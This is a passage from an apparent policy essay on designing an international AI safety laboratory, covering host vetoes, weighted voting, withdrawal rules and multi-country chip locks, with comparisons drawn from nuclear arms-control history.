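The draft by Scher and colleagues is the best evidence for this worry. They think superintelligence could kill everyone, so they have good reason to want a strong inspectorate. Yet they give the United States and China a veto over it, because they think decision-making power has to reflect geopolitical realities. They also concede that the political will for their treaty doesn't yet exist. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that AI governance may end up as a patchwork of overlapping institutions, in which case an unwilling government could join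 a looser one.

Baker finds the same instinct throughout nuclear history. For example, the Soviet Union rejected inspections under the first arms limitation agreements because it feared espionage.

A veto can let one member obstruct the rest. Wasil and colleagues describe the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control group that decides everything by consensus. Russia has used this rule to hold up changes to the lists of controlled goods, and the other members have no formal way to expel it. A laboratory that gave its host a veto over safety findings might attract the host but fail to reassure anyone else. The other members would be paying 60% of the cost of a project whose dangers only the host could act on.

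Members could make the rules easier to accept without going that far:

- They could weight votes by dues. If restarting a run took three-quarters of the dues, the host would need only B and one other member, instead of any three.
- They could phase in the sixth rule. Findings might be advisory for two years and binding after that, unless a majority voted for a delay.
- They could let any member suspend the rules in an emergency, provided that it did so publicly and that all high-risk runs stopped in the meantime.
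- The largest members could open their own national AI projects to the authority.

Nuclear history offers some support for most of these rules. Baker points out that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, because states wanted experience of inspections before accepting more. The START I treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union suspend most of its verification while they dispersed their nuclear forces in a crisis. Nuclear-weapon states reportedly eased other countries' fears of a commercial disadvantage by accepting safeguards on their own civilian plants.

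Starting with a weak rule is the riskiest of these concessions. The IAEA's early limits lasted until the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, and the world was lucky that Iraq had not finished a bomb. An AI laboratory might not get a warning before harm is done, so the stronger rule should take effect on a fixed date unless there is a vote to delay it.

If the host still wanted more, the other members should compromise on the sixth rule before the first or the fifth. A well-meaning host loses little by explaining why it wants an evaluator removed or by paying its dues on time. Its fear that a mistaken finding could halt a project worth billions is more legitimate. Weighted votes would address that fear while still requiring the host to convince someone else.

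The laboratory also has more to offer than the IAEA. Wasil and colleagues note that agreements often attract members by sharing benefits, such as help with civilian nuclear power. Members of the laboratory would get access to models they couldn't build alone, and could lose that access if they left. This gives the founders a reason to insist on decent rules, at least with every country except the one or two that could build such models themselves.

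### A host that closes the door

No voting rule helps if the host's police lock the evaluators out and its engineers keep the machines running. The host would be breaking the treaty, but the IAEA's experience in Iran shows that a government can stay in breach of its obligations for a long time.

To make withdrawal difficult, a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and to surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips under supervision. This works only if the state cooperates, and the researchers admit that penalties did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the NPT. The draft lets other states sabotage or bomb a data centre as a last resort, but four governments would be very unlikely to bomb a laboratory they had paid for, especially in a country with nuclear weapons.

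A more useful suggestion of theirs here is that chips could carry locks that stay open only while several countries keep renewing permission. In the five-member laboratory, the chips might need new permission every day from at least three members. If the host seized the building, the chips would stop within about a day unless two other members gave permission.

The lock would have to withstand engineers with physical access to the chips and months to work on them, and Scher and colleagues describe some related technical methods as still at an early stage. The lock also wouldn't protect a model the host had already copied, because the host could move the weights to its own data centres and carry on there if it had enough chips of its own.

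The choice of host therefore matters a great deal. In the example, the host is also the largest contributor and probably has the most computing power outside the laboratory. If E were the host, it could still lock the other members out, but it would lose a project ten times the size of its own contribution and might have nowhere to run the stolen model. The members can insist on a host like E only before construction starts. Once €10 billion worth of machines are in the largest member's territory, that member has little reason to agree to move them.
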